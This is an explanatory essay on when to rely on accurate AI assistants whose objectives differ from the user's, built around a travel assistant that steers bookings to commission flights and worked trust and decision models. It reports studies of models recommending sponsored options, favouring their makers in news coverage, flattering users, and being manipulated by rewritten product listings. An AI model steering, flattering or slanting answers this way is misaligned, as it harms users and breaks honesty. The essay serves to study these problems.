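# When to rely on accurate AI whose objectives differ from the user's

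## Why might an accurate assistant still not deserve deference?

An AI assistant is a program, usually a chat-based large language model, that answers questions and makes recommendations in ordinary language. People often act on the answers it gives them about health, work, money and shopping. The vendor, the company that builds or deploys the assistant and earns money from it, may also have a stake in those answers. Someone deciding whether to follow an assistant therefore has to consider both how often it is right and whose interests its recommendations serve.

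A travel assistant may know flights well and, on most days, suggest one as good as the user would have found in an hour of searching. But its vendor earns a commission on bookings with a few airlines. Suppose a user wants to fly from Lisbon to Zurich on a Friday morning, and two nonstop flights leave at about the same time. One costs 140 euros and the other 210, and only the more expensive one earns the vendor a commission. The assistant recommends the more expensive flight. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 of 23 language models did the same more than half the time when given a similar choice.

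*Reliance* is acting on an assistant's output, whatever one thinks of its motives. The traveller relies on the assistant if she books the flight, even if she suspects the commission. *Deference* means going further and letting the assistant's judgement replace one's own on a question. She defers if she stops looking at fares herself. Trust differs from both. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and people can rely on an assistant without trusting it, for instance when they have no time to look elsewhere.

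Suppose the vendor advertises that the assistant gets 95 percent of flight questions right. That is its *measured accuracy*, the share of correct answers on a test set that someone chose and scored. A *divergent objective* is a goal, such as selling commission flights, that the assistant gets from training or instructions and that can favour a different answer from the one best for the user. A *conflict case* is a decision in which the divergent objective and the user's interest favour different answers. The Friday flight is a conflict case, but a question about trains from Zurich airport is not, nor is a booking where the cheapest suitable flight also pays the commission. The *steering rate* is the share of conflict cases in which the assistant recommends what serves the divergent objective. If the traveller meets ten conflict cases in a year and the assistant picks the commission flight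 in six, the steering rate is 60 percent, however well it does on everything else.

### How researchers score reliance

Most research on whether people follow AI too readily uses a simple experiment. A participant judges a case, sees an AI system's recommendation, and gives a final answer, which the researchers compare with the right one. Following a correct recommendation counts as good reliance, following a wrong one as over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one as under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies, and in 20 of them participants gave an initial answer before seeing the advice. Ten of the 22 measure only whether the final answer was right. Another ten measure how often participants who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often those who were initially right rejected wrong advice. These measures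 differ in what they count as skill, but all of them classify the advice as correct or incorrect against a known answer.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from a system that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. They followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the system was no more accurate in those cases than when they disagreed. Because the researchers scored correct and incorrect advice separately, they could tell that the display had made the system more persuasive without helping participants catch its errors.

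The scoring has critics on statistical grounds. A traveller who follows advice that had a 90 percent chance of being right, and is unlucky, has made no mistake, yet the usual method records over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction as well. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the AI too little. Yet the usual scoring attributes most of their losses to following it when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues propose to measure reliance as a probability instead:

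γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is the person's final choice, y_AI is the AI's recommendation and y_H is the person's own first answer, so γ is how often someone sides with the AI when its recommendation differs from their first answer. This is narrower than reliance in the everyday sense, which includes cases where the two agree. The appropriate level of γ is the level a rational decision-maker would reach by maximising expected payoff. This definition corrects the treatment of bad luck, and it also requires the researcher to supply a payoff rule, which scores each choice given the true state of affairs.

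Neither method settles what makes a recommendation correct. The correct answer about a used car's price is the same for every user, but the correct Friday flight depends on the traveller. Suppose the test's answer key accepts any nonstop flight from Lisbon to Zurich that leaves before nine. The 210-euro flight passes, so the assistant gets a point for accuracy and the traveller gets a point for good reliance, even though she is 70 euros worse off than she needed to be. The scoring can guide her decisions only if "correct" means "best for the user", and the procedure doesn't check this. Guo and colleagues' framework could handle the case if someone included the fare in the payoff rule, which would then count the same booking as a loss.

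*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) objects that the common measures of reliance presume a known right answer, which relationship or career advice rarely has. It proposes a measure based on outcomes, under which someone overrelies if she follows the assistant and does not get what she wanted. This works better for open-ended advice, but it would probably still miss the problem with the Friday flight, because the traveller wanted to be in Zurich by noon and she was. She never sees the lower fare she could have paid. To score the case properly, a researcher has to compare the recommendation with the best option open to the user and know which options paid the vendor.

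### Three kinds of error

When an assistant fails to give the best answer, the failure may be random, follow a regular pattern that benefits no one, or follow a pattern that favours somebody. A single accuracy score counts all three the same way.

Experiments on shopping agents give examples of the first two. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had language models buy from a mock online shop. In one test, the listings were identical except that one cost slightly less. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, missed the cheaper listing about 9 percent of the time. Older models missed it more often, though a 10 percent discount sharply reduced their failures. These errors are close to random, since they cost the buyer a little and benefit no particular seller.

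The same researchers shuffled products around the page and found that all three models they compared preferred the top row. GPT-4.1 also leaned strongly towards the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the third and fourth. Telling a model to ignore position helped little. A buyer who delegated her shopping to any of these models would systematically get worse choices than the available products allowed. But no seller gained, because the researchers had placed the products at random.

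*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) gives a clear example of errors that favour someone, although it measures tone and completeness rather than whether answers are correct. Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourably each model treated each story. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker more favourably than the other companies. The estimates were 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, on a scale where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else. Finke and Casper found no such tilt for Google, Meta or Alibaba. They do not know whether the companies intended the tilt, caused it by accident (for example, by training on their employees' writing), or had no part in it because the models developed it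 unprompted. Whatever the cause, a reader who asks one of these models about a scandal involving its maker gets a softened account.

Only errors caused by a divergent objective are more common where another party gains. Suppose an assistant with no such objective misreads fares and so misses the better of two flights one time in ten. It will do so equally often whether the more expensive flight pays a commission or neither flight does. Its steering rate, the share of commission cases in which it misses the better flight, will be 10 percent from carelessness alone. If the commission influences the recommendation, the assistant will miss the better flight more often when the more expensive one pays. A steering rate is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate in matching cases where no other party gains.

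Systematic errors with no interest behind them also cluster, but around their own causes, such as a product's position in the top row of a page. They benefit a particular party only by chance, unless someone exploits them. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite a seller's product description to suit the models doing the buying, and in a quarter of their experiments a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases. A marketplace that learned of an assistant's preference for the top row could likewise sell places there. The bias would then favour whoever paid, even though the assistant had not changed.

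To detect whether an interest influences a model's answers, researchers change who benefits and keep everything else the same. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not be mistaken for bias toward a sponsor. Finke and Casper compared how each company's models handled that company's controversies with how the same models handled other companies' controversies, and with how other models handled the same stories. A user in a single conversation sees one recommendation and has nothing to compare it with, so she can't tell whether a bad recommendation comes from a misread fare or from bias toward a sponsor.

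Commercial assistants can acquire a divergent objective from the pursuit of approval, engagement or vendor revenue. Training on people's ratings rewards answers that please them, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did. A vendor that tunes its assistant for time spent or return visits rewards whatever keeps people talking. Advertisers and sellers may also pay to reach the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google brought advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025 and that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users cannot check for themselves whether a system operates in their interests.

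The travel assistant is a worse case than the advertising that large vendors describe, because a commission on what it recommends affects the answer itself. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the vendors' documentation mostly shows clearly labelled sponsored units. In ChatGPT, these may appear below the response for some users of the Free and Go plans, where they don't affect the answer as long as the two are kept separate.

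### Two opening positions

Philosophers call the case for following a more accurate assistant the track-record argument, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets it out for AI systems. Suppose the traveller finds the best flight 70 percent of the time and the assistant finds it 90 percent of the time. If she overrules the assistant on a share q of occasions, with no special ability to spot its mistakes, her accuracy is 90 − 20q percent. She does best when q is zero, so weighing her own opinion against the assistant's only lowers her accuracy, even though it feels prudent.

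Lange presents this argument without accepting it in full. He thinks users should treat a reliable system's output as a strong reason to weigh alongside their own, and hold back where, for example, there is evidence of systematic bias. He does grant that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without economic pressure. That is plausible for a program that reads X-rays in a hospital, but false of the travel assistant. A defender of the argument can reply that if the commission makes the assistant recommend worse flights, those flights are already counted as errors in its 90 percent score, which is still higher than 70. On this view, users don't need to consider the assistant's motives separately.

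That reply holds if the score came from decisions like the traveller's, with conflict cases appearing as often as she meets them, and if the scorer judged each answer by what was best for her. If no airline in the test set paid a commission, the score would leave out the harm it was assumed to include.

One position is that users should not follow an adviser that works for someone else. An early statement of it is *Can You Trust AI?*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by a security expert and a data scientist. It asks whether a chatbot planning a holiday chose the hotel because it suited the user or because the chatbot's maker got a kickback. The essay predicts that invented facts will largely disappear within a few years, but still advises treating an AI's travel tips as sceptically as a billboard. Its objection is that users cannot see how a company has trained and instructed its assistant,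 which better accuracy would not change. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) adds that such an assistant has no fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put another person's interests before one's own, and so could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge.

As a general rule, this position excludes too much. Salaried doctors and shop assistants also work for someone else, and a traveller who refuses all such advice will again find the best flight 70 percent of the time. A commercial interest also doesn't always affect the output. Google has a reputation to protect, but Finke and Casper found no bias in its models. The models in Allouah and colleagues' shop were less likely to buy a product when it was tagged "sponsored".

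Lange borrows a definition of authority from the philosopher Jäger that accommodates both positions. Someone is an authority for a person on a given subject if that person rightly believes them to be "able, and prepared" to help her reach her goals. The track-record argument concerns ability, but being prepared to help is a separate requirement, which writers on trust usually divide into benevolence and integrity.

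## How do reliability, benevolence and integrity differ?

The division into ability, benevolence and integrity comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wanted to explain why an employee trusts one colleague more than another. They reviewed 23 earlier accounts, one of which listed ten characteristics, and argued that three explain most of what makes someone trustworthy. They noted that Aristotle had made a similar division, into a speaker's intelligence, character and goodwill.

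*Ability* is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular field. An engineer can be excellent at technical analysis but poor with customers, so her colleagues may trust her with one job and not the other. For an AI assistant, ability (or reliability) is the competence to consistently get the task right.

*Benevolence* is a disposition to act for the good of the person who relies on you. Mayer and colleagues describe it as wanting to do that person good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Their example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague although nobody requires or rewards it. A hotel that treats guests well to get repeat business isn't benevolent in this sense, even if it treats them as well as a benevolent host would.

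*Integrity* means keeping to principles, such as honesty and disclosure, even when doing so puts you at a disadvantage. Mayer and colleagues add that the person deciding whether to trust must find those principles acceptable. Otherwise, someone who consistently put profit above everything else would count as having integrity. People judge integrity by how consistently someone has behaved, what others say about them, and whether their actions match their words.

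In this model all three qualities are perceptions, so it explains why people trust but not whether their trust is justified. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested the model in a 14-month field study. Trust in top management rose after employees got an appraisal system they found more acceptable, and perceptions of the three qualities accounted for the link. This is good evidence about what leads people to trust, but it doesn't show that the managers had become more trustworthy. Someone deciding whether to follow an assistant needs to know which qualities it really has.

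### When one quality is missing

Mayer and colleagues use the mentor to show that someone can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose an employee tells her manager about a mistake she made. If he is highly competent and scrupulously honest but has no attachment to her, he may use the information in whatever way most helps the company, even if that harms her. Similarly, the travel assistant shows ability without benevolence when it reads both fares correctly but picks the one that pays its vendor.

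A well-meaning mentor who lacks ability can do damage too. If he doesn't know who in the organisation should hear about what, he may harm the career he is trying to help. Similarly, a passengers' association might run a free assistant that takes no money from airlines but works from last month's timetable. If it sends a traveller to a cheap Friday flight that now leaves on Saturdays, she is stuck in Lisbon even though no one steered her for their own gain.

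The third case is an adviser that discloses a conflict of interest and still acts on it. Suppose the travel assistant discloses that its vendor earns a commission on the 210-euro flight, then recommends that flight without mentioning the cheaper one. Everything it displays is true, and the disclosure gives the traveller a reason to look elsewhere, but it doesn't improve the recommendation. On Mayer and colleagues' definition, whether the assistant has integrity depends on which principles the traveller accepts. It does if she thinks an adviser may sell whatever it likes once it has declared its commission, but not if she thinks it should also tell her about the cheaper flight.

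Predictability is a separate quality. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict his reaction perfectly, so they keep quiet. An assistant that always picked the flight that pays a commission would be just as predictable. The traveller could allow for this, but she would have no more reason to trust the assistant.

### From colleagues to automation

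Engineers needed a version of the model for machines, which have skills but no obvious attachments or principles. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on systems such as autopilots and process plants and grouped the grounds for trusting them into three categories. *Performance*, which they match to ability, is what the automation does and how dependably. *Process*, which they match to integrity, is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. *Purpose*, which they match to benevolence, is why its designers built it.

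Performance corresponds closely to ability. Process corresponds less closely to integrity, because an algorithm can suit its task even when there is no principle for it to follow. An operator tends to trust automation more when she understands how it works, but she can easily understand an algorithm that doesn't serve her interests, such as one that ranks flights by fare and then moves those that pay a commission to the top.

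Purpose and benevolence match least closely. Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended. For an autopilot, this is a reasonable substitute for benevolence, since the designers and the pilot both want the aircraft to arrive. But the travel vendor built its assistant partly to sell flights that earn it a commission. When the traveller books the 210-euro flight, she is using the assistant as its designers intended, so it rates high for purpose and low for benevolence.

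Lee and See also restate benevolence as alignment between the two parties' motives, which drops part of the original idea. If someone's own motives will lead him to do what you want anyway, you have little at stake, so Mayer and colleagues call this cooperation without trust. For example, when the cheapest suitable flight also pays the commission, the traveller gets the right flight even if the vendor isn't benevolent.

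The two schemes classify reliability differently. An earlier study listed "reliability" as a ground for trusting managers. Mayer and colleagues place it under integrity, while Lee and See place it under performance. Another study's "value congruence", meaning shared values, falls under integrity in Mayer and colleagues' scheme and purpose in Lee and See's. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) describes a later extension that adds predictability as a fourth quality. A survey in which users rate an assistant as "reliable" could therefore be measuring its competence or its honesty, depending on the scheme behind the questions.

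### Trust and reliance

Philosophers have asked whether words like benevolence apply to machines, and their answers depend on how they distinguish trust from reliance. Most treat trust as a kind of reliance with "some extra factor" (Hawley 2014, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but they disagree about what that factor is.

Annette Baier's influential 1986 account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes trust from reliance by how people react to failure. People are disappointed when someone they merely relied on fails them, but they can feel betrayed when they trusted that person. The traveller would be disappointed if she missed her flight because her alarm clock stopped, but she would have grounds for feeling betrayed if a friend had promised to wake her and then couldn't be bothered. On this view, people who monitor and constrain others may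 rely on them but do not trust them. A traveller who checks all her assistant's recommended fares on another site is therefore relying on the assistant without trusting it.

Some philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance by goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes their view that if you are counting on someone to behave selfishly, you don't trust him, however sure you are that he will. Hawley rejected the appeal to motives and explained the difference by commitment instead. She imagined a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges the quantity. You might come to rely on her leftovers, but she hasn't committed to feeding you, so you aren't trusting her to do it. Kelsall also bases trust on commitment but denies that trust is a form of reliance.

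Suppose the vendor advertises that its assistant "finds the best flight for you", and the traveller has always assumed that the vendor cares only about money. On the goodwill account, she never trusted the vendor, so it cannot have betrayed her. On Hawley's account, she could still trust it to keep its word, and the 210-euro recommendation breaks that word. Goodwill is close to benevolence, and keeping a commitment is close to integrity. Hawley's account seems to describe commercial dealings better, since customers seldom expect affection from a company but do expect it to deliver what it advertised.

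### Can an AI system be benevolent?

Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition", or by their own will. Lee and See say that automation lacks intentionality, which makes purpose, the heading that covers loyalty and benevolence, the hardest of their three to carry over from people to machines. If that is right, users can rely on a system without a will, such as the travel assistant or the alarm clock, but they cannot trust it or be betrayed by it.

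This view does little harm to the traveller's decision. It leaves her asking how often the assistant finds the best flight and what it does when a commission is at stake. Those are the right questions, because she overpays whether or not the software wanted her to. But the view leaves out the people who negotiated the commission and decided that it should affect the ranking, and they do have wills. Mayer and colleagues' wording also leaves room for error, because it refers only to whether the truster *perceives* volition. Lee and See point out that people may attribute motives to machines as these acquire human characteristics such as speech. A user may therefore feel betrayed by a chatbot, but this would not show that it had a will.

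One can instead look for benevolence and integrity in the people behind the system. Lee and See say that automation embodies its designers' intentions. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) go further and treat trust in AI as trust in relationships with the people who develop and deploy it. They warn that calling an artefact trustworthy can obscure human responsibility. If a design encourages over-reliance that leads to deception, the designers have violated norms of honesty and respect.

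For the travel assistant, this approach identifies the right party, because the vendor took the commission and could have told the traveller about it or kept it from affecting the ranking. The approach works less well when nobody meant to favour anyone. Suppose the vendor takes no commissions but trains its assistant on ten years of bookings by human travel agents who did take them. The assistant could learn to prefer the same airlines as those agents. Examining the vendor's motives would reveal nothing wrong, and the traveller would still get the worse flight. Finke and Casper could not rule out that a similar accident caused the tilt they found.

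Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, look instead at what the system is for and how it reaches its answers. Alongside ability, they define "intention benevolence" as how benevolent the intentions behind the technology's creation are, including its intended use and intended compliance with standards such as privacy. They define "process integrity" as how appropriate the system's way of operating is to the user's goal. Their examples of the latter include the absence of flawed logic and "optimizing for the right goal". They deliberately set aside trust in the company that makes the system.

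This covers the ordinary commission and also the assistant trained on old bookings, whose ranking serves the wrong goal even though no one chose that goal. It classes both as failures of process integrity, whereas Mayer and colleagues would see the commission mainly as a lack of benevolence. So the assistant could do well when assessed on its stated purpose but badly when assessed on its ranking, because the vendor may sincerely intend both to help people find flights and to earn commissions while doing so.

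Ignoring the vendor can also mislead the user. Suppose an auditor finds on Sunday that the assistant ranks flights purely by price and convenience. On Monday the vendor signs a contract with an airline and adds an instruction to favour the airline's flights. The underlying model hasn't changed, but the audit no longer describes what the traveller is using. She would have had some warning if she had also asked how the vendor makes its money.

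Much of the disagreement depends on whether benevolence requires wanting someone's good or only a disposition to act for it. A disposition needs no will or feeling, and an assistant would have it if it kept recommending the 140-euro flight even when the other one paid. A defender of the goodwill account can reply that this is a poor imitation of benevolence, because a friend has her own reasons for staying loyal, whereas a vendor can remove an assistant's good behaviour in an update. That is a reason to keep checking the assistant's behaviour and the vendor's incentives, but it does not show that the behaviour is worthless to the traveller while it lasts. She needs to know about the disposition to choose a flight, and whether the assistant has a will matters more when she decides whom to blame.

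### What evidence bears on each quality

Ability is the easiest to check, by comparing answers with known results in the same field. Integrity can be judged by comparing words with conduct. If the vendor says that commissions never affect the ranking, researchers can test this by changing which flights pay a commission, as Wu and colleagues did. The same test provides evidence about benevolence, which shows when serving the user would leave the other party worse off. Contracts and pricing pages can show whether such cases are likely to arise.

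Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when third parties can already vouch for someone's honesty. They expect benevolence to matter more later, as the two people get to know each other. This pattern probably doesn't apply to the travel assistant, because after fifty bookings the traveller knows a good deal about its competence but still hasn't seen the fares it left out.

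Early automation researchers often had little reason to separate reliability, benevolence and integrity. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, people supervised a simulated industrial process, and their ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. That was sensible, because nobody stood to gain if the controller made a bad decision. The finding is a weak guide to assistants whose vendors can gain from bad advice.

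A track record is also mainly evidence of ability. Suppose two travel assistants each find the best flight 95 percent of the time when no commission is at stake. One always tries to serve the traveller, while the other picks the commission flight whenever there is one. Over a hundred bookings without a conflict of interest, both are equally likely to earn any given score, so even a high score gives the traveller no reason to think she has the loyal one. Ten bookings with a conflict of interest, properly scored, would quickly distinguish the two.

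The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the wider problem of how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot judge the subject herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
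- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policy makers ask much the same questions.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because she usually can't check their premises. Goldman thinks she can still learn something by watching whether each expert answers the other's objections, but he warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect only good coaching. This warning applies even more to language models, which can fluently defend either flight.

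Agreement counts only to the extent that the second expert would have noticed the first one's mistakes. Goldman makes the point with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that the 210-euro flight is the best one for the traveller, and suppose assistant X has already endorsed it. If assistant Y endorses it too, her odds on H should change by the factor

Pr(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H true) / Pr(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H false)

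If Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, the factor is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. If Y agrees 90 percent of the time when X is right and 45 percent when X is wrong, the factor is 2, so agreement doubles the odds that X is right. Two travel assistants that run on the same language model, or take their listings from the same commission-paying booking service, may share their mistakes, giving a factor close to 1. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement with whoever issued them, so they have a related weakness. Some are also easier for a vendor to fake than others. Liao and Sundar recommend signs of trustworthiness that take the maker effort or money to produce, such as a record of outside audits, over those that take little, such as a displayed accuracy figure.

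On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could arise because companies choose to fund trials of their more promising drugs, but a difference that large is hard to ignore. Interests can distort even sincere opinions, so an expert's honesty does not remove the concern.

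Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, and he explains how she could check one without being an expert. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right earns credit with people who could not have made them. Some of the travel assistant's claims can be checked in the same way. If it gives a departure time of 9:40, the traveller will find out on Friday whether that was right, but she won't learn from taking the flight whether it was the best one for her. She can therefore easily collect a track record of the assistant's ability, but it is hard to collect one of its benevolence.

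A novice can often discover an expert's interests fairly easily, by contrast. The traveller might learn about the commission from the vendor's terms of service without knowing a single fare. Goldman advises a novice to place more trust in the unbiased expert if she has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no evidence of bias in the first, and no other reason to prefer either. But the traveller may have no unbiased assistant of equal ability to turn to, and the one with the commission may still find the best flight more often than she does by herself.

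## When is it rational to follow an accurate adviser that wants something else?

If the traveller can't find an unbiased assistant, she has to choose between the one that earns commissions and her own judgement. The right choice depends on how well she and the assistant each find flights, how often the vendor's interest conflicts with hers, and how often the commission determines the recommendation when they conflict.

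### A worked example

Suppose each booking is a choice between two flights, one of which is better for the traveler. On her own, she picks the better one with probability q = 0.7. The assistant picks it with probability a = 0.9 when its vendor has no stake. A share c of her bookings are conflict cases. In a share s of those, the assistant recommends the worse flight because of the commission. In the other conflict cases, it still picks the better flight with probability a.

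Defined this way, s leaves out ordinary mistakes, which would raise the measured steering rate slightly, to 1 − a(1 − s).

If she always follows the assistant, she gets the better flight in this share of her bookings:

(1 − c)a + c(1 − s)a = a(1 − cs)

On the left, (1 − c)a covers bookings without a conflict, and c(1 − s)a covers bookings where there is a conflict but the commission doesn't determine the recommendation. When the commission does determine it, she gets the worse flight, so those bookings add nothing.

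Always following beats deciding alone if a(1 − cs) is greater than q. Dividing by a and rearranging gives the break-even point:

cs = 1 − q/a = 1 − 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.22

The product cs is the share of all her bookings that the commission determines. If this share is below about 22 percent, she finds the better flight more often by always following the assistant than by never following it.

Now let c be 0.2 and s be 0.5. That value of s is not especially pessimistic, since most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The commission then decides 10 percent of her bookings, and always following gives her 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. Over a hundred bookings, her options compare as follows:

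| Policy | Right in the 80 bookings without a conflict | Right in the 20 conflict cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Always follow | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| Follow only outside conflict cases | 72 | 14 | 86 |

Always following the assistant is clearly better overall than deciding alone, but in the conflict cases it gets only 9 of 20 right, which is worse than tossing a coin. She does best by following the assistant when the vendor has nothing at stake and deciding for herself otherwise.

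Even in conflict cases, following the assistant can make sense if it seldom steers. Its accuracy in these cases is a(1 − s), which exceeds q when s is below the same figure of 0.22. An assistant that steered in one out of ten conflict cases would be right in 81 percent of them, compared with 70 percent for her.

The break-even point also depends on how well the user chooses alone. A frequent flyer who finds the better flight 85 percent of the time should stop following the assistant once the commission decides about 6 percent of her bookings. For someone who can only guess, the break-even point is 44 percent, so the same assistant can be worth following for a beginner but not for an expert. If the vendor signs up more airlines and c rises from 0.2 to 0.5, always following finds the better flight 67.5 percent of the time, which is worse than deciding alone.

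### Adding the cost of mistakes

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that an ordinary mistake costs 1 and a mistake in a conflict case costs k. The expected cost per booking is then

deciding alone: (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.3)k = 0.24 + 0.06k

always following: (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.55)k = 0.08 + 0.11k

The 0.55 is the assistant's error rate in conflict cases, 1 − 0.45. Always following the assistant and deciding alone do equally well when 0.16 = 0.05k, or k = 3.2. When k is higher, always following is worse, even though it gets 81 bookings right instead of 70.

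The traveller's k could easily be above 3.2. If an ordinary mistake costs her 20 euros and a commission flight costs her 70 euros more than the alternative, as it did on Friday, then k is 3.5. Across 100 bookings, her mistakes would cost 900 euros if she decides alone, 930 if she always follows the adviser, and 580 if she follows it only outside conflict cases.

That last policy is hard to carry out, because she can rarely tell which bookings are conflict cases. If she knew that the commission flight was the worse one, she wouldn't need advice. She might, however, find out that one of the flights pays a commission. Suppose this is true of 40 bookings in a hundred, and in 20 of those the commission flight is the better one. If she decides alone in all 40, she gets 82 of the hundred bookings right, about the same as if she always followed the assistant. Her mistakes cost about 660 euros in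 total instead of more than 900, but that saves her only 6 or 7 euros for each search she does herself. If a search takes an hour, she may reasonably decide to put up with some steering toward commission flights.

For a single booking, she also needs only an average estimate of s, because her accuracy falls linearly as s rises. If she thinks the assistant is equally likely to always steer or never steer, following it again gives her an expected accuracy of 81 percent. Over many bookings, it would help to know which kind of assistant she has. Economists who study strategic communication ask how much she could learn from the advice itself.

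### Deferring when goals are shared

Beyond flight bookings, philosophers have asked what would justify letting someone else make any kind of decision for you, starting with the case where you both want the same outcome. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that you *value* an expert if you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own for every decision you could face. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The payoffs remain yours, and the expert supplies only the probabilities.

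They then describe what you must think of the expert's opinions to be willing to do this. You *totally trust* an expert if, for every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E_you is your expectation and E_expert is the expert's. In words, if you learned that the expert's estimate of something was at least t, your own estimate would be at least t too. Dorst and colleagues prove that you value an expert if and only if you totally trust her.

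An example shows why a failure of total trust makes delegation unwise. Suppose the assistant estimates how much a flexible ticket will save the traveller, and its estimate is always either 30 or 50 euros. When the estimate is 50, she expects to save only 40, so total trust fails at t = 50. If she lets the assistant choose between the ticket and a certain saving of 45 euros, it will choose the ticket whenever its estimate is 50. Each time, she expects to save 5 euros less than the certain amount, so she would do better to take the 45 euros every time. A choice like this can be constructed if and only if total trust fails at some value of t.

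You can have total trust in an expert without copying their opinions. *Local Trust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that explains these results informally, describes a forecaster called Alice who always puts the chance of rain at 0, 25, 75 or 100 percent. Before hearing her forecast, you put it at 40 percent. If you learn that her forecast is at least 75, you move to 75, as total trust requires. But if you learn that it is exactly 75, you move only to 70, because you think she is a little overconfident at that level. You would still rather let Alice accept or refuse bets on rain for you than decide yourself using your original 40 percent. But you would do better still to hear her forecast and then decide for yourself. For example, if a bet costs 72 cents and pays one euro when it rains, Alice will accept it at 75 percent, and you will rightly refuse it at 70.

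Dorst and colleagues also show that you totally trust an expert about a quantity if and only if you expect her estimate to be more accurate than yours on *every* reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people who want to score well on it have an incentive to report their honest estimates. Expecting the expert to do better on one such measure is not enough, so users should be cautious about a single accuracy score.

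Their counterexample can be applied to air fares. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a fare will rise by 100 euros before Friday. She thinks her assistant is equally likely to put the chance at 90 or 40 percent. She also thinks the fare would rise 80 percent of the time after a forecast of 90, and never after a forecast of 40. On the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, she expects the assistant to score 0.165 and herself to score 0.24, where lower is better. Now suppose she can pay 85 euros for insurance that pays 100 if the fare rises. The assistant would buy it after every forecast of 90 percent, and she would expect to lose 5 euros each time. Using her own estimate of 40 percent, she would never buy it. So even an assistant that shares all her goals and has the better score can be the wrong one to put in charge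 of a particular decision.

Most deference is also limited to certain subjects. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Their accuracy result covers this limited deference because it holds for one quantity at a time. They suspect that the link between trust and decisions holds for limited subjects too, but they prove only part of it.

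### Deferring when goals differ

These results all assume that whoever decides uses the traveller's payoffs, so none of them applies directly to the travel assistant. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop that assumption. They point out that people already delegate to others whose interests differ from theirs. People pay financial advisers fees they would rather not pay, and see doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like, because the advisers and doctors are competent enough to make up for it.

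Their model has three factors. *Accuracy* is how good the assistant's beliefs about the world are. *Alignment* is how closely its objectives match the user's. *Reach* is the range of options it can access and act on, which may include some that the user doesn't have. The user may be uncertain about all three.

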